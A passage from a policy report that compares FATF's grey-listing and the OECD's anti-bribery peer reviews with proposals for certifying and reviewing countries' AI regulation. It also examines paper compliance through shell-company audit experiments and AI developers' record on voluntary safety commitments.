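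"Myth" may also be too strong a word for what ministers believe. A minister who knows that the evidence is mixed could still decide to reform. If a country has a GDP of $50 billion and there is only a 10 per cent chance that grey-listing would cost it the 7.6 per cent of GDP in the IMF paper, the expected loss is $380 million, far more than the price of some new laws and a better financial intelligence unit. On this view reform is insurance, and it makes sense even if the loss never happens.

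Fear of a listing leads to promises more often than results. In Vietnam, it prompted deputy prime ministers to take up the issue twice and led to a new plan, but the work was still unfinished more than a year after the last deadline. Vietnam has also had little reason to panic. By its government's figures, foreign companies invested a record sum there in 2024, its first full year on the list.

### Certifying countries for AI

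The closest AI counterpart to FATF's lists is a proposal by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They suggest that governments set up an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies or individual models.

Governments would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each would write the standards into its own law and regulate its own developers. The new organisation would then assess each country's system and certify the countries that met the standards. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries of goods whose supply chains involve AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries inputs for AI, such as specialised chips.

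The proposal allows governments to make both bans a condition of certification. Every certified country would like to keep trading while the others bear the cost of the ban, but one that did so would risk losing its own certificate. FATF's grey list has nothing comparable, and even its blacklist leaves members to decide how to carry out its calls for action.

Air safety has a list with a penalty attached. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation regulators, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. This penalty does not depend on how the market reacts. Mexico failed in 2021 and did not regain its rating until 2023, and its airlines could not open new US routes in between.

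What an uncertified country would lose under the AI proposal depends on which exports the ban covers. Suppose Vietnam failed certification. If the ban covered only AI models and services, Vietnam would lose almost nothing, because it exports few of them. If it covered every product made with the help of AI, it could stop a large share of Vietnam's exports, including phones from factories that use AI to spot defects and furniture that a designer sketched with a chatbot. Customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a chair whether AI helped to make it. American shops and the foreign companies that own many of the factories would also fight such a ban, and Vietnam could challenge it under world trade rules. The narrow ban would therefore put too little pressure on countries to get certified, and few governments would expect the broad one to be enforced.

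A threat to stop selling chips is easier to believe. Malaysia's quick response to the American chip rule of November 2026 shows that governments take such a threat seriously. Losing access to chips would deprive a country of data centres it wanted, but would hardly affect one that only used AI services from abroad.

FATF's history suggests that fear of a list can outlast the evidence for that fear, but also that the fear had a real basis at first. In 2000 FATF published its menu of sanctions together with its criteria, the countries behind it controlled most of the world's finance, and Nauru soon became an example of what listing could do to a country. Banks already employed people to look for risky customers and paid fines if they missed them. An AI list would start without most of this. No importer today asks how well a supplier's country oversees AI, and no private company sells ratings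 of countries' AI oversight that banks or insurers must consult. Countries would probably ignore a list with no penalty attached until one of them suffered for being on it.

An AI list would also name the wrong countries if it copied FATF's early practice of judging non-members. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and no coalition is likely to stop buying goods from either country. A middle-income country without a developer could easily meet standards for frontier training by passing a law that applied to no company there. The organisation could avoid this problem by copying FATF's 2024 criteria and giving priority to countries with a great deal of computing power. The list would then cover a few middle-income countries that host data centres and leave out most others.

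FATF's procedure would therefore transfer to AI fairly easily, but the fear that makes governments respond to it would not. If governments made access to chips depend on certification, the threat of losing that access could get Malaysia or Brazil to act quickly, even if no one carried it out. A general trade ban, or a list of names with no penalty attached, would give most middle-income countries little reason to act.

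## Peer review and imitation among regulators

FATF bases its lists on reports by visiting teams of experts from other countries. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery, which monitors the Anti-Bribery Convention, sends similar teams but keeps no grey list or blacklist. Both systems also bring regulators together to train one another and compare laws, so rules can spread without threats.

### How the OECD reviews a country

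The Working Group has reviewed countries in four phases. Phase 1 checks whether a country's law matches the Convention, and Phase 2 examines how the country applies that law. Phase 3 concentrated on enforcement, according to *Planning for OECD Phase 4 is under way*, by the South African campaign group Corruption Watch. Phase 4 began in 2016 and covers enforcement results, advice the country has not yet followed, and problems common to many members. A country that joins the Convention starts at Phase 1.

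Under the OECD (2023) guide to Phase 4, two member countries lead each review, and each normally sends two experts, who work with OECD staff. Where possible, one of the two countries should have a legal system like that of the country under review. The government answers a standard questionnaire and some questions specific to that country. The team then visits for two to four days to meet officials, judges, members of parliament, companies and campaign groups. Government officials may attend the meetings with people outside government but should not intervene. An employee may say less about being sacked for reporting a bribe if a ministry official is in the room.

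The team drafts a report with recommendations, and the whole Working Group debates it in three readings. The Working Group adopts the report by "consensus minus one", meaning the reviewed country can have its objections recorded but cannot veto the findings. The OECD publishes the report, and the country's government must put at least the summary and recommendations on its websites in a national language within two months. Within two years the government reports back in writing, and the Working Group marks each recommendation as fully, partially or not implemented.

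Each country also helps examine two others during a five-to-seven-year cycle. The scheme is cheap to run because the lead countries pay their own experts' travel costs and the reviewed country pays to host them.

### From extra reports to a due-diligence warning

When a government keeps failing, the Working Group can increase the pressure. The guide lists 11 measures, and the Working Group may use them in any order or invent others. OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of the March 2025 meeting shows most of the milder ones in use. The table also includes a mission to Switzerland in June 2025, which MLex's *Switzerland risks diminished role in foreign-bribery enforcement, OECD group says* (2025) describes as typically a serious step.

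| Measure | Countries facing it in the first half of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Extra or faster reports | Germany, on company liability |
| Letter from the chair to a minister | Norway, Spain |
| Request for the ambassador to attend a meeting | Denmark, which had missed two reporting deadlines |
| Action plan | Mexico; Poland, whose plan the Working Group found insufficient |
| Sub-group to monitor progress | Hungary |
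| High-level mission to meet ministers | Peru, Slovenia, Switzerland |

Most of these countries are rich, so the Working Group puts pressure on rich members as well as poorer ones. At the same meeting it asked the United States to report back on its pause in FCPA enforcement. Denmark apologised for its delays, which suggests that officials dislike looking careless in front of colleagues they meet four times a year.

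The heavier measures are public. The Working Group can issue a formal statement of concern, list an ignored recommendation online, or suspend a country's progress to the next phase. After a confidential warning, it can also announce that a country's poor record may justify closer checks on that country's companies. If it did this to Mexico, a German firm might demand more documents from a Mexican builder before bidding jointly with it, even if the builder had never paid a bribe. This announcement is the closest the Working Group comes to FATF's lists. None of the 11 measures is a fine, a trade restriction or expulsion.

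### How FATF grades a country

A complete mutual evaluation takes up to 18 months, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. FATF's president picks the assessors from a pool of trained national experts, and the country being evaluated has no say. The assessors first study its laws and regulations on paper for about four months and grade technical compliance with each of the 40 Recommendations, from compliant down to non-compliant. They then identify the country's greatest risks and travel there to grade effectiveness in 11 areas as high, substantial, moderate or low. The country must prove that its system works.

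FATF used to look mainly at a country's laws, but it now gives more weight to effectiveness because experience showed that laws alone were not enough. A country can get the top rating for a law that makes banks report suspicious payments and still do badly on effectiveness if its police don't read the reports.

The assessors present their draft to a meeting of all FATF members, who can overrule a grade only by consensus, not counting the country under review. A single member that agrees with the assessors can therefore keep a poor grade in place. The OECD's Working Group adopts reports by consensus, so a single ally of the reviewed country could in principle block a report until its wording is softened.

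FATF has about 40 members, and its nine regional bodies review most of the other jurisdictions committed to its standard. GIABA, an institution of the regional bloc ECOWAS, does this in West Africa. In January 2026 it revised the procedures for its third round of evaluations (GIABA, 2026). The core procedures are the same for all the regional bodies, so officials from Ghana and Nigeria assess their neighbours against FATF's standard, and their own countries are assessed the same way. Experts from regional bodies can also train as FATF assessors. Some of the people who enforce the Recommendations now come from countries that had no part in writing the first ones.

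### Mexico, reviewed since 2000

Mexico joined the Convention in 1999. OECD's *Monitoring and evaluation* lists full reviews in 2000, 2004, 2011 and 2018, with follow-up reports between and after them. The Working Group repeatedly called for companies to be liable for foreign bribery and for a law to protect employees who report it.

Mexico did change its law on company liability. The OECD (2011) asked it to amend and enforce its rules, and it had adopted new ones by the 2018 review. But the OECD's *Mexico Phase 4* (2022) records that the rules were spread over three laws, that it was unclear how these laws related to one another, and that state-owned enterprises still could not be held liable.

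Mexico passed no law to protect whistleblowers, although the Working Group had first recommended one in 2011. The new company rules made a law more urgent, because a company could now get a lighter penalty for having a whistleblower protection programme. If the company broke its own programme and punished an employee for reporting a bribe, the employee had no statute to rely on.

By March 2021 Mexico had partially implemented 11 of the 2018 review's 20 recommendations and had not implemented the other nine. It had detected no new cases of foreign bribery in two years, and no Mexican case had ever moved past investigation. It had dropped one investigation for lack of jurisdiction, although a Mexican corporation wholly owned the company concerned.

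When Mexico reported again in June 2022, it had fully implemented one recommendation, through an online course that taught officials about their duty to report foreign bribery. The Working Group made its concerns public that month in OECD's *Mexico should urgently address long-standing concerns over foreign bribery enforcement* (2022). In March 2025 Mexico presented an action plan on both subjects, but the Working Group was concerned that the country had no foreign bribery investigations. It told Mexico to report again in December and said it might then consider further measures.

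*Mexico and its long-overdue debt to corruption whistleblowers* (Pérez Morales, 2026) reports that Mexico still had no general whistleblower law in June 2026. Pérez Morales, a former president of Mexico's National Anti-Corruption System, was in a group that worked on a proposed law and found that Congress lacked express constitutional power to pass it. A bill to amend the constitution followed in April 2024. While the bill was pending, the group wrote a protocol for prosecutors, which anti-corruption prosecutors adopted in January 2026. The protocol forbids retaliation and requires prosecutors to assess the risks to anyone who comes forward. But it binds only the prosecutors' offices that signed it, so a private employer can still sack a whistleblower without breaching it.

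Mexico has done better on money laundering. FATF's *Mexico's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2023) rates the country "compliant" on five of the first 14 Recommendations and "largely compliant" on the other nine, including customer due diligence. That year, FATF raised its grades on two Recommendations where the original evaluation had found Mexico only partially compliant or worse. These grades cover laws and regulations, which are easier to improve than enforcement. But Mexico also needed only to pass a statute to protect whistleblowers, and it did not. A bad FATF evaluation can lead to a public listing that finance ministries fear, whereas Mexico had ignored the Working Group's advice for over a decade and faced only some critical press releases.

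### What Brazil did and did not change

Brazil was one of the two countries that led Mexico's review, and its officials approved the criticism of Mexico's whistleblower rules. Brazil had the same weakness. Its own review in October 2023 found that neither of its main whistleblower laws properly protected people who report foreign bribery, and recommended that Brazil pass legislation.

Brazil reported back in March 2026, and the OECD (2026) follow-up report found that it had fully implemented four of 35 recommendations, partially implemented 15 and not implemented 16. Brazil had not corrected its own failure on whistleblowers after examining another country's. The Comptroller General's office, which enforces the corporate bribery law, had begun to set up an internal working group, but there was no timetable for a law.

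The record is better where agencies could act on their own. Federal police opened four new foreign bribery inquiries, and prosecutors won convictions in two trials, both now under appeal. The tax authority had uncovered one of these schemes, and customs officers had uncovered the other. Prosecutors and the Comptroller General's office signed a cooperation agreement. New rules also give a company that reports its own bribery the full two-thirds reduction in its fine if it meets certain conditions, where the old rules offered "up to" two-thirds. But Brazil still punishes bribing a foreign official less severely than bribing a Brazilian one. This breaches the Convention, and only Congress can change it. The Working Group called the lack of progress on reforms that need Congress "worrying".

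In both countries, then, peer review produced training, guidelines and agreements between agencies, but few statutes. It is hard to say how much of this the reviews caused, because Brazil's police and prosecutors had their own reasons to pursue bribery after the Lava Jato scandal. The grades also depend partly on what governments tell the reviewers. The Working Group marked a recommendation on auditors as fully implemented based on Brazil's own reading of a new accounting rule, though the group had not been able to test that reading with practising auditors.

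Outside pressure can matter later even if a legislature ignores it at first. It did in Brazil, where the bill that became the Clean Company Act was ready when the 2013 protests created demand for it.

### Copying without threats

Rules can also spread through the contacts around the reviews. The Working Group's OECD page describes a yearly Global Dialogue with countries outside the Convention, and networks in which prosecutors and investigators share their methods. A country thinking of joining can become a "participant", which lets it observe meetings and learn what reviewers will expect. In March 2025 Mauritius presented its final report as a participant and pointed to a 2023 act that reformed how it handles financial crime. Saudi Arabia reported on a roadmap that included new legislation and self-assessments of its progress. Both countries were changing their laws before the Convention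 bound them.

A government drafting a money-laundering law can start from a model. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and the International Monetary Fund have published one for civil-law countries, and they worked with the Commonwealth on another for common-law countries. A small finance ministry with two lawyers can adapt one in weeks, with help from a consultant who has done the same for its neighbours. The models are written in FATF's vocabulary, which the consultant and the later assessor also use, so the resulting laws are much alike.

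Pérez Morales's blog post on the Mexican protocol shows how such help works. A bureau of the American embassy co-hosted the first working session in June 2023, and the drafters later travelled to Washington to study American practice. A coalition of campaign groups also gave support. The post cites the United Nations convention as the source of Mexico's obligations and does not mention the Working Group, which had been asking for the same protection since 2011.

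Sharman gives such networks an important role in the spread of AML rules, but their influence is hard to separate from that of fear. Mauritius had spent much of 2020 and 2021 on FATF's grey list, and Saudi Arabia hopes to join a treaty whose members value their reputation. Few countries have adopted either set of rules without the prospect of a reward or penalty, so the separate effect of imitation is probably smaller than the number of near-identical laws suggests.

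### The AI laws that middle-income countries have copied

AI offers a clearer case of imitation, because no international body grades or lists countries for their AI laws. Some middle-income governments have copied foreign rules anyway, mainly from the EU.

| Country | Status | What it took from the EU | Duties on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | President signed the law in November 2025; in force since January 2026 | Risk levels, a list of banned uses, labels on AI-made content | None specific to them |
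| Vietnam | National Assembly passed the law in December 2025; in force since March 2026 | Risk levels, checks on high-risk systems, labels | None specific to them; developers and deployers must report serious incidents |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies | Risk levels, banned uses, extra duties for general-purpose models | The Senate's text requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks |

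The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, in addition to its rules on general-purpose models. A program that screens job applicants therefore counts as high-risk however simple it is. Vietnam and Kazakhstan copied the use-based rules, which makes sense for countries whose firms mostly deploy AI. A Vietnamese bank may well use software to decide on loans, but no Vietnamese company trains models near the EU threshold.

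Brazil's Senate went further, but its duties on general-purpose models are broader than the American ones. They cover harms to fundamental rights and the spread of false information as well as physical danger, and they do not require a safety framework like California's. An American developer that already follows the EU's Code of Practice would need to do fairly little more to meet them.

The frontier rules have so far spread to South Korea, a high-income country with companies that hope to train models large enough to be covered. The country's AI law, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on models above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the American state laws.

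Vietnam's incident-reporting requirement is the exception, and it supports the earlier judgement that incident reporting is the duty that spreads most easily between countries. A Vietnamese bank whose AI assistant paid out money on forged instructions might have to tell its own government, whereas the Nigerian bank in the earlier example had no such duty. The law is less specific about what happens next. The government would need staff who could recognise that the fault lay in a foreign model, and a contact at the developer who would answer.

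These laws spread without grey lists, partly because governments want investors to see them as modern and exporters to Europe may prefer rules they already know. The choice of model also depended on what was available. The EU had a complete statute that a ministry could adapt, while California's law, signed only in September 2025, came too late for lawmakers in Hanoi and Astana to use as a model.

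### Existing bodies that could review AI rules

The closest thing to a network of AI regulators began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes are government bodies that test AI models or study how to test them. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only middle-income country among them. The members have since renamed the network, replacing "safety" with measurement and evaluation.

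Their joint work consists of several institutes testing the same model and comparing results. In the first exercise, on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, they found that small differences in method could change the scores. This is useful groundwork for a common standard, as meetings between investigators are for bribery cases. But none of the institutes has a mandate to visit another country and assess its government.

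For AI, the OECD runs something closer to a questionnaire than a peer review. In October 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the Hiroshima code. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report how they follow it by answering set questions on matters such as testing, security and incident handling. The OECD publishes the answers, and the first 20 reports appeared that April. It does not verify the answers, make site visits or give grades. Reporting is voluntary, so a careless developer can choose not to take part.

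Britain's "Manchester Compact" could go further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November 2026, in a speech published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and Britain will seek agreement on it during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, so middle-income countries would help write the text instead of being handed it. It also includes the United States and China, whose consent is much harder to get than that of the seven governments that founded FATF.

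FATF began its reviews about two years after the G7 created it. At that pace, a compact agreed in late 2027 could lead to first reviews around the end of 2029. That would be quick for diplomacy, but the models under discussion in 2027 would be obsolete by then.

### What a reviewer could inspect

A review of AI rules could copy FATF's two sets of grades. For technical compliance, assessors would check whether the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect model weights and report incidents. California could pass most of that test today. For effectiveness, they would ask the state how many incident reports it had received, who read them, what staff did in response, and whether anyone had compared a developer's conduct with its framework.

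The OECD compiles allegations of foreign bribery from the press, so reviewers can ask a government why it never investigated a particular case. Brazil found one of its own cases in this compilation. Public databases of AI incidents could serve the same purpose in reviews of AI regulators. For example, if newspapers had reported that a model helped someone break into a hospital's records, reviewers could ask why the regulator had no file on it.

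Reviewers would have difficulty seeing the most important facts about a frontier model, which are the results of dangerous-capability tests and the state of the developer's security. Publishing either could help attackers. The OECD's procedure does not require a country to disclose information that its laws protect, and it removes confidential details from reports. An AI review under the same rules could establish that a regulator had read the test results, but usually not whether it had understood them.

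A peer review that covered only frontier AI rules would, like a FATF-style list, concern only a few countries. The argument for FATF's regional bodies is that launderers go where checks are weakest. The same argument supports a wider scheme for AI, because model weights can be moved, and so can a training run if the new country has enough chips. Malaysia would therefore be worth reviewing for the security of its data centres and its checks on who rents them, and Kenya for incident reporting by deployers.

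Staffing such reviews looks manageable. Suppose 30 governments joined, each had one review every six years, and each team had four visiting experts, as at the OECD. That makes five reviews and 20 expert places a year. Most of the places could go to lawyers, bank supervisors and cybersecurity officials, since the reviews judge a government's system. Each team would also need someone able to tell a serious test of a model from a superficial one. Most people with that skill work for the developers, which can pay them far more than a ministry can, or for a few national institutes. Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, while many middle-income countries had no institute at all. Governments could find five specialists a year only if Britain and a few others kept lending them, and the reviews would then look like rich countries grading poor ones. FATF spent years training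 assessors in its regional bodies to dispel that impression.

Testing the models themselves is a different and far more demanding task than peer review among regulators. If a compact promised "independent checks" of every frontier model by a body of national experts, that body would compete for the same few specialists in every round of checks.

Peer review is the part of the two older regimes that governments could most easily rebuild for AI, because it costs little, does not rely on controlling access to dollars or chips, and can be applied to any law. The experience of Mexico and Brazil suggests that in its first ten years or so it would produce reporting portals, training and guidance, with statutes following where local politics allowed them. Imitation has already worked faster, giving Vietnam and Kazakhstan AI laws within two years of the EU's. But those laws leave out almost everything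 that concerns frontier models, and reviewers would have little reason to ask for it in countries where no one develops such models.

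## Compliance on paper

Some countries have passed anti-bribery and anti-money-laundering laws but done little to apply them, and some companies treat the rules the same way. Paper compliance means adopting the laws, policies and records that a rule requires without the conduct they are meant to produce. The best evidence comes from research on anti-money-laundering rules, because researchers have posed as customers to see what firms do.

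### Telling paper compliance from other failures

Other failures can look similar from outside. Suppose a law requires a bank in Nairobi to find out who owns each company that opens an account. The bank has a written policy, yet launderers still get accounts.

| Failure | What happens at the bank | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Paper compliance | Clerks have the time and tools to check owners but file whatever the customer sends | Inspectors who test real files, and penalties |
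| Incapacity | One officer is responsible for 40,000 accounts | Money, staff and training |
| Partial compliance | Clerks check new customers but not those who joined before the law | A deadline for the remaining checks |
| Badly designed rule | Clerks collect a utility bill from every owner, as the law asks, and launderers bring genuine bills | A different rule |

Paper compliance does not require bad faith, since clerks may just be doing what their predecessors did. One way to distinguish it from incapacity is to look at how much money and effort the missing step would take. If a bank skips a step that takes very little of either, a lack of means is not the reason.

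A state can also comply on paper by committing to an international standard and then failing to make its own firms follow it. The firms may still be fully obeying their national law.

### Why organisations adopt rules and don't follow them

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) gave the classic explanation of compliance on paper. Studies of real workplaces kept finding that people broke the rules, ignored decisions and got things done informally, although earlier theorists had assumed that departments, procedures and job titles existed to coordinate the work.

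Meyer and Rowan argue that many of these structures serve another purpose, which is to make an organisation look well run. Once society regards certain departments and procedures as signs of good management, an organisation that has them attracts money and support more easily and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not they improve its work. Researchers later applied this idea to FATF's lists, which they called a "rational myth".

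Approved procedures can be expensive to follow strictly because they are general and don't fit every case. A bank may have to demand proof of address from a farmer whose house has no address. Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations cope by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure while letting daily work depart from it. Organisations protect this arrangement by not measuring results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count the patients they treat rather than the patients they cure. Inspections become ceremonial, and outsiders who depend on the organisation often prefer not to look too closely either.

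The argument applies best where results are hard to judge. Customers can tell whether a car works, so a carmaker cannot survive on good procedures alone. Nobody can count the laundering that a bank has prevented, so examiners look at its policies and files instead. The theory predicts that banks' compliance departments will look alike while their practice varies widely. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their argument but did not test it. They did not regard decoupling as fraud, because staff who believe in the formal system often work hard to get good results.

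### Buying an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business and exists to hold money or property. Launderers prefer shell companies whose owners nobody can trace. Since 2003, FATF's rules have required governments to make sure the authorities can find a company's real owner. Corporate service providers, the firms that set up and sell companies, are supposed to identify their clients.

Sharman, working alone, first tested whether providers that set up companies ask for proof of identity. In 2007 and 2008 he wrote to 54 of them in 22 countries, stressing confidentiality and low taxes as a criminal might. Forty-five offered their services, and 17 of these were willing to set up a company without proof of identity. Thirteen of the 17 were in OECD countries. Only four of 28 providers in places often called tax havens were willing to do so.

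Sharman then repeated the test on a much larger scale with the political scientists Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson. *Global Shell Games* reports on more than 7,400 emails they sent to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. They invented 21 consultants, some harmless and others with the marks of corrupt officials or terrorist financiers, and assigned them to providers at random. Any difference in the replies was therefore due to the customer's profile and not to the kind of provider that received it.

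*Global Shell Games* (Sharman 2014) reports that about half of providers' replies to its emails did not ask for certified photo identification, and a quarter asked for no photo identification at all. Providers mostly treated obviously risky customers like safe ones, though they were warier of possible terrorist financing. American providers took more care when told, falsely, that the US tax authority enforced the identification rule.

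Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, report results for 1,639 providers in 176 countries. They counted a provider as fully compliant only if it asked for certified or notarised photo identification.

| Providers in | Did not reply | Offered a company without full checks, as a share of all emails | The same, as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries | 46.6% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
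| Tax havens | 33.5% | 23.6% | 35.5% |
| Developing countries | 55.5% | 24.7% | 55.6% |

The replies include 230 outright refusals. Of the 980 providers willing to sell a company, 59 per cent did not ask for full identification.

The study concludes that providers in rich countries did worse than those in developing countries, but this depends on how one counts providers that ignored the email. If ignoring it counts as caution, developing countries did slightly better. The researchers later sent the silent providers a harmless enquiry, and fewer than 5 per cent answered, which suggests that most ignored emails of every kind. Going by the replies alone, rich and developing countries did about equally badly, and tax havens clearly did best. But rich countries did worst on the most basic check. When the email mentioned no rule, 14 per cent of OECD providers offered a company without asking for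 any photo identification, against 8 per cent in developing countries and 4 per cent in tax havens.

FATF's grades for customer checks, both for banks and for businesses such as company providers, predicted almost none of this variation in what local providers did. Its grade for transparency of company ownership explained less than 4 per cent.

A provider might ask for more documents after the first emails and before the sale. But Sharman's earlier study followed 45 providers up to the last step, and none changed its requirements. The sample also consisted of providers with a public presence, which probably behave better than those that avoid attention.

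A lack of resources cannot explain the results, because asking for a certified copy of a passport takes one line in an email. In some American states, though, the government was at fault. The United States had accepted FATF's standard, but states such as Delaware and Nevada did not require providers to identify a company's owners, so a provider there could sell an anonymous company without breaking local law.

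The havens probably have a better record because they had more to lose from FATF's blacklist and because some of them license and inspect their providers, which Britain and the United States did not do at the time. The same international rule therefore produced real checks where somebody supervised the providers.

### Asking thousands of banks for an account

A shell company is of little use for laundering without a bank account, and banks face far more supervision than company providers do. In their next experiment, the three researchers registered 12 real shell companies and tried to open accounts for them. They approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 firms that arrange accounts for clients, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

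The place of registration signalled the kind of risk. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles suggested secrecy, those from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, and a company and a trust from Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. Companies from Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. The researchers also set the companies' stated yearly revenue at $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, to see whether banks relaxed their standards for richer customers.

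FATF tells banks to take a "risk-based approach", with more checks on riskier customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, found that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all, whether in replying, offering an account or identifying the owners. Banks more often refused or ignored companies with signs of terrorist financing. Signs of secrecy hardly changed the response rate, and banks that replied to companies with these signs followed the identification rules less often. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that they had to identify the real owner, so a hired representative's passport would have been enough.

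More revenue did not make banks more eager either. A bank that weighed profit against the risk of a fine should respond to both, but these banks did not respond to either. The researchers think this may be because banks follow fixed routines, which fits Meyer and Rowan's theory well.

The results contradict the claim in banks' written policies that they judge each customer's risk and adjust their checks to match. The experiment does not show that banks are careless. A bank that asked every customer for the same strict documents would also show no sensitivity to risk, and a bank that replies to an email has not yet opened an account.

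### What the rules cost three island states

Paper compliance matters partly because it is expensive. Sharman and Mistry's *Case Study Synthesis, Conclusions and Future Directions*, the closing chapter of a study for the Commonwealth, estimates what new rules on money laundering and tax information cost Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu, which all sell financial services to foreigners. It draws on questionnaires, interviews and workshops with regulators and firms.

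| Country | Estimated cost, 2002–2005 | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | $40 million | Direct costs to government, banks and management companies |
| Barbados | $45.6 million | Direct costs to private firms only |
| Vanuatu | $6.25 million | Direct costs, plus fees lost when offshore banks left |

These figures come from partial answers and a lot of extrapolation, and they cover different things, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, Vanuatu's cost was roughly a quarter of one per cent of its small economy every year.

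Firms and regulators struggled to name any benefit. They did not report less local laundering, more seized assets or less corruption. Many said the rules had improved their country's reputation, but they could not point to any business this had brought. In Vanuatu, most of those who had claimed a better reputation later said the country had only avoided the damage of being blacklisted.

Financial intelligence units illustrate how little the spending had to do with the work. Mauritius employed 27 people to handle about 70 suspicious-transaction reports a year, which is what one would expect if a country built the office because FATF's standard called for one. Vanuatu's unit had only one person and lacked the capacity to do its job.

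Some of the rules did change conduct. From 2002 Vanuatu required every offshore bank to have an office in the country, staff it with at least one full-time employee and keep its customers' records there. Within a year the number of offshore banks fell from 36 to seven. A bank cannot meet that requirement with a policy document, and an inspector can check it by visiting the address.

The study shows that the rules' costs outweighed their benefits for these three countries, but it cannot show the same for the world as a whole. If a Russian or American criminal lost a convenient bank in Vanuatu, people elsewhere benefited, and nobody measured that benefit.

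### Good laws and weak results

FATF's grades also show that countries comply more in law than in practice. FATF (2022) reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 Recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Assessors judge effectiveness from results, and 97 per cent of 120 countries had low or moderate grades for preventing laundering through private firms. Only 10 per cent supervised those firms effectively. While 52 per cent had adequate laws on company ownership, only 9 per cent applied them with substantial success. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

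The gap between the grades for laws and the grades for effectiveness is real, but the comparison exaggerates it. FATF updated the grades for laws whenever a follow-up report raised them, while the grades for effectiveness date from each country's original evaluation. If a country passed a law in 2016 and learned to enforce it by 2020, its grades would reflect the new law but not the better enforcement. FATF also attributes some low grades to governments not having had time to act, which is incapacity or delay.

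Another test is how much criminal money the authorities take away. The estimates vary a great deal.

| Source | Share of criminal money intercepted |
|---|---|
| UN drugs and crime office, 2011 | Less than 1 per cent |
| The same UN report, in a news summary | About 0.2 per cent |
| Ronald Pol, 2020 | Less than 0.1 per cent |
| Trade press, citing FATF | 1 to 2 per cent |

The UN's estimate appears in the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011), and OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, gives the more exact figure. The highest figure comes from Compliance Week's *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role*. Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), compares about $3 billion recovered with $3 trillion of criminal money and more than $300 billion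 spent on compliance. Pol acknowledges in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the data are poorly validated and the findings cannot be definitive.

The highest of these estimates is at least 20 times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. If the true total were half of Pol's $3 trillion, the share recovered would double to only 0.2 per cent. No plausible correction would make the share large. FATF (2025) itself rates more than 80 per cent of jurisdictions as low or moderate at recovering criminal assets.

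A low seizure rate does not prove that the rules fail, because they may deter some crime or make laundering slower and more expensive, and seizure figures would not show either effect. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) examined the system in several ways and concluded that it was expensive and apparently far from effective, though they accepted that its effects are hard to measure.

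### The case for rules that nobody uses yet

The experiments with shell companies avoid that difficulty, which defenders of AML policy emphasize, by measuring conduct directly. They record whether a provider asks for a passport, which does not depend on how much money criminals launder.

A better defence is that a law passed for the wrong reasons can still be useful much later. FATF describes the new statutes as a firm basis for authorities to "follow the money". Criminal laws generally cannot apply to conduct that was legal at the time, so prosecutors can use a law only against conduct that took place after legislators passed it.

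Brazil made money laundering a crime and set up a financial intelligence unit in 1998, but prosecutors at first made little use of the law. In 2003 the federal judiciary began sending laundering cases to specialised courts. One of these courts, in Curitiba, handled the Lava Jato case, which started as an inquiry into black-market money dealers and later reached Petrobras. Many of the convictions that followed were for laundering. Without the 1998 law, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against the people who moved the money.

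The law was not enough by itself. Judges had to specialise, and a 2013 law made it easier for prosecutors to offer suspects lighter sentences in return for evidence. The results were also fragile. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled the convictions of former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and ruled that the judge in Curitiba had been biased.

The defence therefore holds for statutes, which cost little to keep until someone is ready to enforce them. It is weaker for routines that cost money every day. The 1998 law could stay on the books without thousands of bank clerks collecting old utility bills in the meantime. A good grade for paper rules can also do harm if reviewers, and the government itself, conclude from it that the work is finished.

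### Whether AI developers keep their promises

AI developers made safety promises before any law required them to, so their record can already be examined. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. But the scores reflect only what companies disclosed, and a company may guard its weights well without describing how.

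At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and a few more joined later. By the end of 2025, the testing organisation METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

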